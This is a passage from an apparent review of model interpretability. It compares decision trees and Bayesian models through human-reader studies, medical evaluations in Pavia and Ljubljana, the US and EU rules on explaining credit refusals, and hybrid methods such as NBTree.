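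*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on twenty data sets, after tuning all the models extensively. It concludes that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. This conclusion is limited, because a readable model can match a complex one on some data sets and still do slightly worse on average.

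*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers covering 430 data sets and finds that neither type of model consistently performs better on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to do better on data sets that were larger or had more attributes, as one would expect if complex models need a lot of data to outperform simpler ones, but their advantage narrowed over time.

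Billa and colleagues compared only readable models, so their results cannot show how much accuracy a user gives up by avoiding a complex one. Across their 79 classification data sets, no method was reliably the best, though a type of GAM had a slight lead. Naive Bayes did poorly on most of the data sets. Methods that search for especially compact models took significantly longer to train.

A trade-off is easier to see on a single data set. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a program that searches for models that perform well and are simple. The example task is to predict days with high ozone levels from 72 attributes. The table shows some of the resulting models, with performance measured by *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen high-ozone day a higher score than a randomly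 chosen other day. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Attributes used | Do attributes interact? | Attributes whose effect can change direction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 0.802 |
| 3 | no | 3 | 0.841 |
| 5 | no | 1 | 0.878 |
| 6 | yes | 0 | 0.872 |
| 11 | yes | 0 | 0.874 |
| 16 | yes | 11 | 0.873 |

Going from one attribute to five raises the AUC by 0.076, but the models here with more than five do no better. The best model the program found performed almost as well as one optimized for performance alone, and used substantially fewer attributes. But even the model with five attributes is harder to follow than a small tree, because it is an ensemble of boosted trees whose outputs a reader would have to add up.

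## Experiments on how well people read trees and networks

A program can minimize the number of leaves or attributes in a model, but only tests with people can show whether the model is readable. These tests measure whether people like an explanation, understand it, or make better decisions with it, and a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants found text explanations of a self-driving car more usable than decision trees, but they predicted the car's actions more accurately with the trees. Watching the car crash also lowered their opinion of the system, although a crash doesn't make an explanation harder to read.

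### Trees, tables and rule lists

Studies of trees have mostly compared them with other ways of writing down rules. In a 2011 experiment, Huysmans and colleagues had 51 novices answer questions about credit decisions using decision trees, rules and *decision tables*. A decision table sets out the conditions in a grid. Quinlan's weather tree would look like this, with a dash where an attribute doesn't matter:

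| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny | sunny | overcast | rain | rain |
| Humidity | high | normal | – | – | – |
| Windy | – | – | – | yes | no |
| Suitable? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the decision tables. A table can contain exactly the same rules as a tree, so layout alone can affect how well people read a model, and a tree may not be the best layout for its rules.

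Trees did better in a survey that Allahyari and Lavesson published the same year, in which 100 people preferred them to rule lists. However, the survey recorded how understandable people found the models, not whether they could use them correctly.

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver et al., 2016) tested which properties of a tree slow readers down, using 69 people's answers to 98 questions. How far down the tree a reader had to go to answer a question mattered most, more than the number of leaves or the number of branches at each split. This supports Lipton's distinction between the size of a tree and the length of a path.

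Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 plausibility judgments on pairs of rules. They found no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains a weak preference for longer ones. This complicates the case for minimal reasons, since an applicant may find them less persuasive than the full path.

There is also little evidence that doctors prefer explanations from a single tree to explanations from an ensemble. A 2025 study of liver disease found no significant difference in how 11 practitioners judged explanations from a tree and from a forest, but a study that small could easily miss a real difference. If each had picked a favorite, at least ten of the 11 would have had to agree for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

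### Help with reading a network

Researchers who test Bayesian networks on readers usually add text or graphics to the diagram, because people have trouble following how evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of others. In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) measured how much such aids improve understanding. They recruited 124 people in the UK through an online platform, all of whom had passed a short tutorial. Almost half had no experience with Bayesian networks before the study.

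One of the test networks concerns an invented skin condition. Visiting a certain beach can cause it, and people who visit the beach are more likely to use a certain sunscreen. If a patient used the sunscreen, a visit to the beach becomes more likely, which raises the probability of the condition by 32 percentage points. The sunscreen also directly lowers the probability by 4 points. The total effect is therefore a rise of 28 points, but a reader can't work that out from the arrows alone.

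Nyberg and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed the network with its probabilities and a scale for describing changes in them. The other three added text, or colors and animations, or both. Participants answered multiple-choice questions and earned 25 pence for each correct answer. The researchers made two versions of each network, with different correct answers, to stop people from guessing by common sense.

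The table shows how much each aid improved the odds of a correct answer, compared with the network alone. If someone has a 50% chance of answering correctly without an aid, an odds ratio of 4 raises that chance to 80%, and an odds ratio of 13.5 raises it to 93%.

| Questions about | Text | Colors and animations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of one finding | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Findings that change each other's effect | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
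| The paths that carry an effect | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

All nine improvements were statistically significant. The middle row includes explaining away, where one cause of a symptom makes another less likely, so help improves people's understanding of even this awkward pattern. The advantage of using both aids together is less certain, and was clear only over graphics alone for questions about a single finding. For questions about paths, the main analysis reports a significant advantage over text alone, but the detailed results give a p-value of 0.075, which is above the usual threshold for significance.

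Much of the gain may come from looking up answers. For example, participants could read in the text that a finding "moderately increases" the probability, then find those same words among the answer options. When they had to combine information about a path with their own reasoning, none of the aids produced a detectable improvement. The explanations made facts about the network easier to find, but roughly an hour of training and testing did not teach people to reason with it.

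On a standard usability questionnaire with a maximum of 100, participants gave the network alone an average of 50 and the versions with aids averages between 58 and 60. Participants who answered more questions correctly tended to give higher ratings, although nobody had told them their scores. In the self-driving car study, by contrast, liking and understanding did not go together.

Babakov and colleagues tested factor arguments, the chains of steps from the observed facts to the conclusion, on 124 members of the public. After an introduction to Bayesian networks, participants took a five-question quiz. Half of them got everything right, and another 29% made one mistake. About 85% understood that evidence can change probabilities against the direction of an arrow, but only 65% could pick out an example of a node.

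The main task used a network about car insurance. In one scenario, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment had cost about ten thousand dollars. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants saw this prediction first without an explanation and then with one. Most found the prediction clear without the explanation, but a large majority still wanted one. After seeing the explanation, most agreed that it was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

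People welcomed the explanation, but these results don't measure how much it taught them. Participants took the quiz before the explanation, and they weren't tested afterwards on whether they could predict how a new fact would change the result. They also rated different statements before and after the explanation, and there was no control group without it. The researchers excluded 25 people who had made more than one mistake in the quiz, so the ratings come only from people who had already grasped the basics. They also excluded 11 others who had answered too quickly or carelessly, which left 88 people in the final analysis.

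The written comments are more informative. Some participants asked where the starting probabilities came from, and others asked how much each fact had contributed. Several noticed that the text and the diagram did not match. The text described one chain of influence at a time, including one that only "weakly" raised the probability of severe damage, while the diagram showed the final probabilities given all the facts. So people with little training could spot a real weakness in the explanation and still rate it highly.

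### Comparing explanations by how clear they seem

Other studies of network explanations also rely on readers' self-reports. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) compared factor arguments with a baseline and an earlier method that presents its explanation in stages. The 25 participants worked in computing or engineering, and only two were experienced users of Bayesian networks. They rated how easy each explanation was to follow and whether it helped them understand the change in probability.

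Babakov and colleagues describe the outcome as favorable to factor arguments. However, participants always saw the baseline first, when the scenario was new to them, and then the other two methods in varying order. Familiarity with the scenario could therefore have helped both later methods.

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, set out to compare four methods. One produces a report on the possible scenarios, another builds arguments from different paths in the network, and another selects the evidence with the most influence on the result. The fourth explains the most probable values of all the unobserved variables, one step at a time. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022) presents the completed study, in which participants reported how well they felt they understood each method.

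Butz (2024), whose thesis *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks* includes the study, explains that doctors were hard to recruit during the pandemic. The researchers therefore replaced the medical example with a murder case and made the survey more like a game. They also included the plain network, disguised as another explanation method, so that participants would judge it on the same terms. This is a useful control because an elaborate explanation adds little if people find the diagram just as clear.

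Nyberg and colleagues cite this research as a rare test of comprehension. But Butz describes it as measuring whether people say they are confident that they understand, so someone who confidently misread an argument would count as a success.

Psychological experiments suggest that some of these methods also put the wrong things in an explanation. For example, a patient with a cough may be likely to have a cold and unlikely to have pneumonia or to smoke. The *most probable explanation*, which is the most likely combination of values for all the unobserved variables, would list all three. Most people would just say that the patient has a cold.

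Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared four ways of computing an explanation from a network. In one experiment, participants gave their own best explanation of an event. In another, they rated explanations the researchers supplied. The most probable explanation matched people's judgments less well than two methods that can leave variables out. One of these, Most Relevant Explanation, selects the values that most raise the probability of the observed event. The other, the Causal Explanation Tree, selects causes by their influence on the event.

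This is a problem for the fourth method in the survey, which describes the most probable explanation. When Butz applied it to a breast cancer network with 16 variables, four of them known, the resulting text covered the other twelve. It included the fact that breast cancer was very unlikely, but gave the size, shape and margin of a possible growth in the same kind of detail. Butz considers the text reasonable for doctors but concedes it is not trivial. A doctor who wants to know only about cancer would probably prefer a shorter account.

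### Whether explanations lead to better decisions

Suermondt and Cooper directly tested people's decisions in their trial of INSITE, the program that identifies influential findings and chains in a network. Six anesthesia residents and seven medical students each diagnosed ten cases. The network had 37 variables and interpreted readings from monitors used during surgery.

For each case, participants first wrote down the possible diagnoses and what they would do next, without the computer. They then consulted the network, with INSITE's explanations for half of the cases and without them for the other half, and answered the same questions again. Each person worked under both conditions, which reduced the effect of differences in skill. The researchers matched the two sets of cases for difficulty and varied the order. An anesthesiologist who had not helped to build either program judged which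 diagnoses were correct.

The table counts case readings, meaning one person's assessment of one case. There were 65 under each condition.

| After consulting the computer | Network only | Network with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong part of the diagnosis list shrank | 13 | 16 |
| Wrong part of the diagnosis list grew | 6 | 0 |
| Participant added a wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Participant planned to act with more confidence | 19 | 31 |
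| Participant planned to act with less confidence | 10 | 4 |
| Participant rated the advice better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |

Explanations mainly helped people avoid new mistakes. If explanations made no difference, all six readings in which the list got worse would fall in the group without explanations only about 1.4% of the time. But that calculation treats the readings as independent, and they came from just 13 people. One or two people who were easily misled by unexplained advice could have strongly affected the result.

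Ratings of helpfulness did not reflect this benefit. They were slightly higher without explanations, though not significantly. Participants were more critical of the network when they had explanations, rating it too simple for the case in 24 readings, compared with 14 without. Suermondt and Cooper treat this difference as significant at p = 0.10, a weaker standard than usual. If the difference is real, the explanations let people see what the network left out, even when its conclusion was right.

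The researchers chose only cases in which the network's conclusion was right, so better diagnosis in this trial meant closer agreement with the computer. An explanation that simply made people more willing to believe the network would have produced the same improvement, but would do harm when the network was wrong. Suermondt and Cooper name this as a question for later research.

People can also make better judgments with a network when they build it themselves. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* gave lay people a program for building Bayesian networks and a little training in it. They solved complicated probability problems clearly better than a control group that had only general training in probabilistic reasoning. But the program computed the probabilities, so the result shows that people can use a network and is weaker evidence that they can read one somebody else has built.

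### A network and a tree in front of the same clinicians

Very few studies show the same readers both a tree and a network for the same problem. Even experiments on networks alone are scarce, and researchers who count them list different ones. Nyberg and colleagues count two earlier quantitative studies of network explanations, the four-method survey and the one on factor arguments. Babakov and colleagues also count two studies with human participants, the one on factor arguments and a test on 16 medical experts. Neither count includes the INSITE trial, and none of these studies showed readers a decision tree.

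Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, come closest to a direct comparison. They asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five specializing in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases, about real patients who had come to its emergency room with COVID-19. The prediction was whether each patient should go home or stay in the hospital.

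For each patient, the clinicians saw a Bayesian network and two explanations of a different model, an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees. One explanation was a decision tree made by the program AraucanaXAI. The other was a bar chart of *SHAP* scores, which divide the credit for a prediction among the attributes.

AraucanaXAI produces a *surrogate tree*, a decision tree that imitates another model so that people can read it. The tree is local, meaning it is grown from cases similar to the patient in question. *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI in medical decision making* (Orłowska, 2024), a thesis on the same experiment, gives the example of a patient with a C-reactive protein level of 16.2, a sign of inflammation, and a white blood cell count of 6.4. The first value is above the tree's cut-off of 6.725 and the second is below its cut-off of 7.545,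 so the path ends at "hospital". The tree can also disagree with the ensemble it imitates, as it did for two of the 50 patients in the study.

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the patient's attributes one at a time. Each attribute gets credit for the change when it appears. Since the change depends on what is already known, SHAP averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

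Here φᵢ is the score of attribute i, n is the number of attributes, and the sum runs over every set S of the other attributes. The term v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the attributes in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the attributes in S come before i.

In the loan example, income and education can be added in only two orders. For an applicant with low income and low education, a model that gives the correct probabilities puts the probability of default at 50% without any information and 67% with both features. If income comes first, it raises the probability by 16.7 percentage points, and education then adds nothing. If education comes first, it adds 13.8 points and income adds the remaining 2.9. Averaged over the two orders, income scores 9.8 points and education 6.9, which add up to the full rise.

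Education gets a substantial score even though it has no bearing on default once income is known. Some SHAP programs avoid this by filling in an unknown attribute with values from all applicants, regardless of this applicant's known attributes, which would give education a score of zero. Both versions present the scores in the same kind of bar chart, which doesn't show that income and education are linked, whereas a Bayesian network would.

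### What the clinicians preferred

The clinicians watched a training video and then assessed ten patients each, with two clinicians seeing each patient. After studying an explanation, they rated two statements from 1 to 6: that it was intuitively understandable, and that it helped them make a proper decision. They then named the explanation they found most suitable for the patient. Overall, they rated the SHAP charts highest, followed by the tree and then the network. The table gives the pattern for each specialty, combining the results of Bergomi and colleagues with Orłowska's more detailed breakdown.

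| | Infectious diseases | Emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | SHAP highest, then tree, then network | SHAP and tree about equal, network lower |
| Helps with the decision | SHAP highest, then tree, then network | No clear difference |
| Most suitable for the patient | SHAP 72%, tree about 25%, network almost never | SHAP 44%, tree 36%, network about 20% |

The network's poor result came mostly from the infectious disease specialists. Emergency clinicians found the network harder to understand than the other explanations but no less helpful. One of them, who spoke aloud while working, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that infectious disease specialists, who have more time and consider more factors, need something different.

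However, even clinicians who saw the same patients disagreed. The researchers compared the ratings within each pair using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was below 0.4, their threshold for moderate agreement, for all three explanations. With only five clinicians in each specialty, the personal preferences of a few could account for much of the difference between the columns.

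The two clinicians who spoke aloud described problems with both the network and the trees. The emergency clinician said the network's "buttons, lines, arrows" were less linear than the clinician's own thinking, and also complained of lines without a clear direction. The same clinician missed having X-ray results in one tree, which used only blood tests. The infectious disease clinician was puzzled by a tree's question about whether difficulty breathing was "less than 0.5", which was how the program wrote a yes-or-no attribute.

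Both clinicians spent the longest on the tree, although it and the SHAP chart had higher ratings than the network. On average, they each spent about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart, 20 to 30 on the network and more than 30 on the tree. A short time can also mean that the reader gave up, and Bergomi and colleagues note that the clinicians often skipped the network.

This experiment supports the claim that busy clinicians prefer a short local explanation to a network diagram with little guidance. It does not show that trees are generally more readable than Bayesian networks, because the two were presented differently. The tree highlighted one path for one patient, while the network appeared as a diagram of many variables with probabilities in red, without the kind of text that improved scores so much in the study by Nyberg and colleagues. The tree also explained an ensemble, so the clinicians never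 judged a decision tree that made the predictions itself.

People can also like SHAP charts without understanding them. Heart-care professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked the charts because the bars and colors gave a quick overview. One approved of a chart because it matched what they would have guessed, and another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most found the charts intuitive after a brief explanation of the labels, but a reader can see which bar is longest without knowing how the program calculated it.

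### What the clinicians decided

The Pavia experiment also included a harder test than the INSITE trial, because half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that the cases included errors, but they agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions they assessed. Orłowska lists the 14 disagreements, of which 11 were with wrong predictions and three were with correct ones.

The clinicians therefore rejected only 11 of the 50 wrong predictions. They also accepted 47 correct ones, so they were right in 58 of the 100 cases, compared with 50 if they had accepted every prediction. In eight of the 11 errors they caught, the model had predicted that the patient would be sent home, but the hospital had admitted them.

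A prediction counted as right if it matched what the hospital did during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best choice. The wrong predictions also tended to involve borderline patients, for whom agreeing with the model is more understandable. Each clinician saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones. The researchers chose this order so that early errors would not turn people against the explanations, but it may have led the clinicians to trust the model just before the errors began.

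The experiment can't show which explanation was responsible, because the clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three and nobody recorded what they would have decided without any of them. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies ask for a decision before and after each explanation, much as Suermondt and Cooper did. That design could test whether the explanation people like best is also the one that most often persuades them to accept a mistake. There is some reason to suspect this, because the emergency clinician ranked SHAP well ahead of the tree and the network but remarked that it pushed toward a decision more strongly than the clinician's own assessment did.

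## What doctors and lenders need from a model's reasons

The clinicians in Pavia gave their opinions in a single experiment, but in Ljubljana, Slovenia, computer scientists worked with physicians for years. They built diagnostic programs from the records of the city's University Medical Center and asked its specialists what they thought of the results.

### The Ljubljana ratings

Kononenko reports a comparison of seven learning algorithms on eight medical data sets. The table shows how suitable each type was for medical diagnosis. LFC is a tree program whose questions can combine several attributes. The nearest-neighbor method shows the doctor the most similar past patients.

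| Algorithm | Accuracy | Transparency | Explanations | Needs fewer tests | Handles missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (Assistant-R and Assistant-I) | good | very good | good | good | acceptable |
| Decision trees (LFC) | good | good | good | good | acceptable |
| Naive and semi-naive Bayes | very good | good | very good | no | very good |
| Neural network | very good | poor | poor | no | acceptable |
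| Nearest neighbors | very good | poor | acceptable | no | acceptable |

The Assistant trees were rated higher for transparency, which corresponds to global interpretability, and the Bayesian classifiers for explanations, which correspond to local interpretability. By these ratings, trees are easier to read as a whole, but a Bayesian classifier's sum of evidence better explains why a particular patient got a particular diagnosis.

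Physicians told the researchers that they diagnose much as a Bayesian classifier does, by adding up the evidence for and against a disease. They also liked explanations that used all the available findings. The path through a pruned tree includes only a few, and physicians often felt that this described the patient too poorly.

Lavrač (1999), in *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine*, describes a rheumatology specialist's reaction to decision trees grown by the Assistant program. The trees were significantly more accurate than medical experts, but the specialist found many of them unnatural and said they "didn't tell enough". The researchers explained that the program had pruned the trees to make them more accurate, and encouraged the specialist to put branches back. The specialist preferred the larger trees despite their lower accuracy.

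However, beating the experts may not have meant much. On one set of rheumatology records, Kononenko found that four specialists averaged 56% accuracy, Assistant's decision trees 61% and naive Bayes 67%, but always naming the most common diagnosis would have scored 66%. A specialist who thought such a tree was missing something could well have been right.

Freitas cites an extreme example from Elomaa's *In Defense of C4.5* (1994), a decision tree that tests only for fever. Doctors would not accept such a tree, however accurate it was. Elomaa was responding to a study by Holte, which found that very simple rules were almost as accurate as C4.5's trees on the most commonly used data sets. Elomaa argued that even this small difference in accuracy was significant.

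### Fewer tests and no computer

Medical tests can be expensive, slow or harmful, and a decision tree requires only those on the path a patient follows. Naive Bayes handles a missing result well by leaving that entry out of the sum, but it doesn't specify which test to do next.

A decision tree uses test results one at a time, much as doctors already do when they investigate some diseases. For suspected coronary heart disease, doctors in Ljubljana started with symptoms and a resting electrocardiogram (ECG), then moved on to an exercise ECG, a heart scan and finally imaging of the arteries. They took each further step only if the earlier results were inconclusive. A standard tree-growing program won't necessarily find a sensible order, though, because it picks the most informative test regardless of its cost or risk.

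Doctors can also use a tree without a computer, which is particularly valuable when a decision is urgent. Lavrač shows a tree that predicts the outcome of a severe head injury from two attributes, the number of abnormalities on a CT scan and a standard coma score. Calculating naive Bayes by hand is practical only for small problems. For a system with 49 attributes and 30 possible diagnoses, a doctor would have to add up 30 columns of 49 numbers.

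### A program for sports injuries

*Induction of decision trees and Bayesian classification applied to diagnosis*, by Zelič, Kononenko and colleagues, describes a diagnostic problem at the Center for Sport Medicine in Ljubljana. The records covered 118 patients with injuries from athletics or handball, and 11 of the 30 diagnoses had only one patient each.

Over ten random splits of the records, naive Bayes was right for 69.4% of the test patients on average, and the best tree program, Assistant-R, for 62.9%. On 20 new patients, the scores were 70% and 47%. (No whole number of patients out of 20 comes to 47%, so the tree's score must involve either fewer patients or partial credit.)

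The advantage of naive Bayes depended on how it treated numerical attributes. With sharp cut-offs it scored 59.4%, less than Assistant-R. It beat Assistant-R when the researchers made the cut-offs fuzzy, so that a value near a boundary counted partly toward the range on each side. The ten splits also never tested the rarest diagnoses, those with only one patient, because each training set had to contain at least half of the patients with each diagnosis.

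The clinic's expert physician preferred naive Bayes for both its accuracy and its explanations, and felt that the trees ignored significant information about the patient. Assistant-I picks questions by information gain, and the physician found its tree illogical. Assistant-R accounts for dependencies between attributes when it picks questions, and its trees matched the physician's knowledge of which attributes matter most.

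Assistant-I's trees had about 21 leaves on average, so many of the thirty diagnoses could not have a leaf of their own. Zelič and colleagues suggest that a separate tree for each diagnosis would give better explanations. They grew such trees and found them about as accurate as Assistant-R's, but left evaluating the trees' explanations for later work.

Naive Bayes could also make a wrong diagnosis look convincing. One of the new patients had a sprained elbow, but naive Bayes gave a finger joint injury a probability of 82% and the sprain only 8%. Assistant-R gave the sprain 13% and several other diagnoses about the same, which is less misleading but not much help to a doctor.

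### How much weight the ratings can bear

The people who built these programs also collected the opinions about them. Kononenko thanks three specialists for providing and interpreting the data, and the same three judged the explanations. The sports-injury evaluation relied on one physician, who worked at the same clinic as one of the paper's authors. Kononenko does not give the number of physicians for the comparison of seven algorithms. The reports are also not independent of each other, since Kononenko and Lavrač both co-wrote the sports-injury paper. However, Kononenko had also helped develop Assistant, so the researchers had no obvious reason to want trees to do badly.

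Another problem Freitas raises is that experts had chosen the attributes. According to Kononenko, physicians try to define attributes that are independent within each diagnosis, because this makes diagnosis easier. Naive Bayes does not double count such attributes, so its accuracy and its explanations benefit. The sports data seem to have had attributes like these, since semi-naive Bayes scored 59.4% on them, ten points below naive Bayes. A bank that records gross salary, net salary and income tax would not have the same advantage.

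Physicians sometimes consider several findings together. Lavrač describes a rheumatology specialist who listed six groups of symptoms that typically occur together. One group linked arthritic joint pain to morning stiffness lasting more than an hour. A plain sum of evidence would count the symptoms in each group as separate findings.

The Ljubljana researchers also didn't test whether the evidence sum helped physicians understand a model or catch its mistakes, as some controlled studies of readers have tried to do. The emergency clinician in Pavia liked the tree because it resembled a mental flowchart, so not all doctors think they reason by adding up evidence. The Ljubljana reports are reasonable evidence that some specialists want a fuller account of a patient than a pruned tree provides, but weak evidence about doctors in general.

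### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A doctor can disregard a model whose reasons are unconvincing, but a refused loan applicant can't, so the law sets a minimum for what the lender must disclose. In the United States, this duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the act's 1976 amendments on the purpose of disclosure. Applicants should learn, for example, that the problem was a recent change of job, not just that they failed to meet the lender's standards.

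Regulation B, as quoted by a poster in the bankers' forum thread *Reg B adverse action*, requires the lender to give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant's credit score was too low is not enough. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

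A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so stating "length of residence" as the reason is enough. But it must disclose the real reason even if the connection to creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car.

An evidence sum suits one of the methods the CFPB accepts for choosing which reasons to report. In this method, the lender calculates how far the applicant's score on each factor fell below the average for all applicants, then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the bank in the loan example uses naive Bayes and treats each attribute's bits of evidence as its score. The applicant with low income and low education scores 1.03 bits below average on income and 0.83 bits below average on education, so the bank would give both as reasons.

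The naive Bayes model did use education in its score, so the bank has described the model correctly. The duty to give reasons protects applicants from a false account of the decision, but not from a model that counts the same disadvantage twice.

The loan tree would give income as the only reason. A path works best when one fact settles the decision. For example, if a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the CFPB requires it to name that factor, which could be a path with a single condition in a tree. A path with six conditions is harder to use because it exceeds the suggested limit of four and doesn't show which conditions were the principal reasons. Some may even have counted in the applicant's favor, such as a steady job that didn't offset a low income. The bank could remove redundant conditions with a program like the one Izza and colleagues describe, but it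 might still have to choose among the rest.

The CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices in May 2025, including one about decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons is part of Regulation B and still applies. Regulation B changed in July 2026, but *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, lists three major changes, none of them to this duty. They concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

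### Explaining automated decisions in the European Union

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

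The GDPR can apply even when one company calculates a credit score and another makes the decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

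In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used in the decision and how it used them. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result may be a suitable way to do this, but simply handing over an algorithm is not enough. If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

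The ruling requires an intelligible reason for one decision, so giving the customer a complete decision tree might not comply, even if researchers consider the tree transparent. The ratings for explanations are therefore more relevant here than those for transparency.

A short path through a decision tree can provide much of this reason. "Your income was below our limit" identifies the data and describes how the bank used them. A Bayesian classifier's evidence sum also identifies the data, but the bank would need to put the bits into words and explain how they add up. In the United States, the bank would have less to explain because it can just list the factors.

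A program can use either a decision tree or a naive Bayes model to work out which changes to an applicant's data would have reversed a rejection, though neither model shows this directly. With a tree, the program looks for the path to acceptance that requires the fewest changes. With naive Bayes, it replaces entries in the sum, starting with the change that helps the applicant most, until the decision is reversed.

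The two models can differ on what would have changed the decision for the same applicant. For the applicant with low income and low education, the tree would have required a higher income, but with naive Bayes more education would have been enough. A bank using naive Bayes could truthfully tell the applicant this, even though it results from double counting.

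## Methods that join Bayesian models and decision trees

A bank can combine a decision tree's path of conditions with a Bayesian classifier's sum of evidence by building one kind of model into the other. A decision tree can end in small Bayesian classifiers instead of fixed answers, and a Bayesian network can store its probabilities in small trees. A program can also fit a Bayesian model and then grow a tree that approximates it, or use Bayes' rule to compare whole trees and rule lists.

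### Trees with naive Bayes in the leaves

NBTree, which Kohavi introduced in *Scaling Up the Accuracy of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (1996), grows a decision tree with a naive Bayes classifier in each leaf. A case follows a path of conditions to a leaf, where the classifier adds up the evidence from the case's attributes. Kohavi wanted a method for large data sets, where naive Bayes often stops improving as cases accumulate. C4.5 was more accurate than naive Bayes on six of nine such data sets, and in most of the comparisons more data would clearly not have changed the order.

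At each node, the program decides whether another question would help:

1. It estimates the accuracy of a single naive Bayes classifier for all the cases at the node, using five-fold cross-validation.
2. For each attribute, it divides the cases by that attribute's values and estimates the accuracy of a separate naive Bayes classifier in each branch. It averages these accuracies, weighting each branch by its number of cases.
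3. It splits on the best attribute if the node has at least 30 cases and the split removes more than 5% of the errors. Otherwise, the node becomes a leaf.
4. After a split, it repeats the procedure in every branch.

This testing takes little computation because a naive Bayes model consists of counts. To test on a fifth of the cases, the program removes those cases from the counts, classifies them and adds them back.

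On the 1,000 loan applicants, plain naive Bayes has an error rate of 32%. Splitting on income lowers the rate to 30%, which removes about 6% of the errors, just enough for NBTree to accept the split. In the low-income leaf, the sum starts at 1 bit in favor of default and education adds nothing, so the double counting disappears.

But splitting on education works equally well. Each leaf then uses only income, so no evidence is counted twice, and the error is again 30%. For an applicant with low income and low education, the sum starts at 0.82 bits and low income adds 0.18. Both trees give the correct 67% probability of default, but one attributes it to income and the other mostly to education. NBTree compares only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the tree that splits on income first.

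Kohavi compared NBTree with its two components, C4.5 and naive Bayes, on 29 data sets. NBTree's accuracy averaged 84.47%, compared with 81.91% for C4.5 and 81.69% for naive Bayes, according to Kohavi's patent, *Bayes rule based and decision tree hybrid classifier*. NBTree beat both on all three data sets with more than 10,000 cases. On chess endgames, NBTree and C4.5 were both much more accurate than TAN. Kohavi used unsmoothed counts for naive Bayes. Smoothing might have raised its accuracy, but it might have helped NBTree's leaves too.

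NBTree's trees were often much smaller than C4.5's:

| Data set | Nodes in C4.5's tree | Nodes in NBTree's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 2,109 | 251 |
| Adult (income) | 2,213 | 137 |
| DNA | 131 | 3 |
| LED digits | 49 | 1 |

Kohavi considers the result as easy to interpret as a decision tree or naive Bayes. That seems fair for the DNA data, where a reader looks at one question and a few tables of evidence. The claim is less convincing for letter recognition, which has 26 classes and 16 attributes. The tree there has 251 nodes, so it has over a hundred leaves if each question has two answers, and every leaf would need more than 400 probabilities even if each attribute had only two ranges.

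In *Hybrid Decision Tree Learners with Alternative Leaf Classifiers*, Seewald, Petrak and Widmer (2001) describe a program that grows an ordinary decision tree and then, during pruning, replaces a branch with a naive Bayes leaf if that works better on held-out cases. Over 27 data sets, this reduced the average tree size from 43 nodes to 24, but they attach little practical significance to the reduction because the leaves are more complex.

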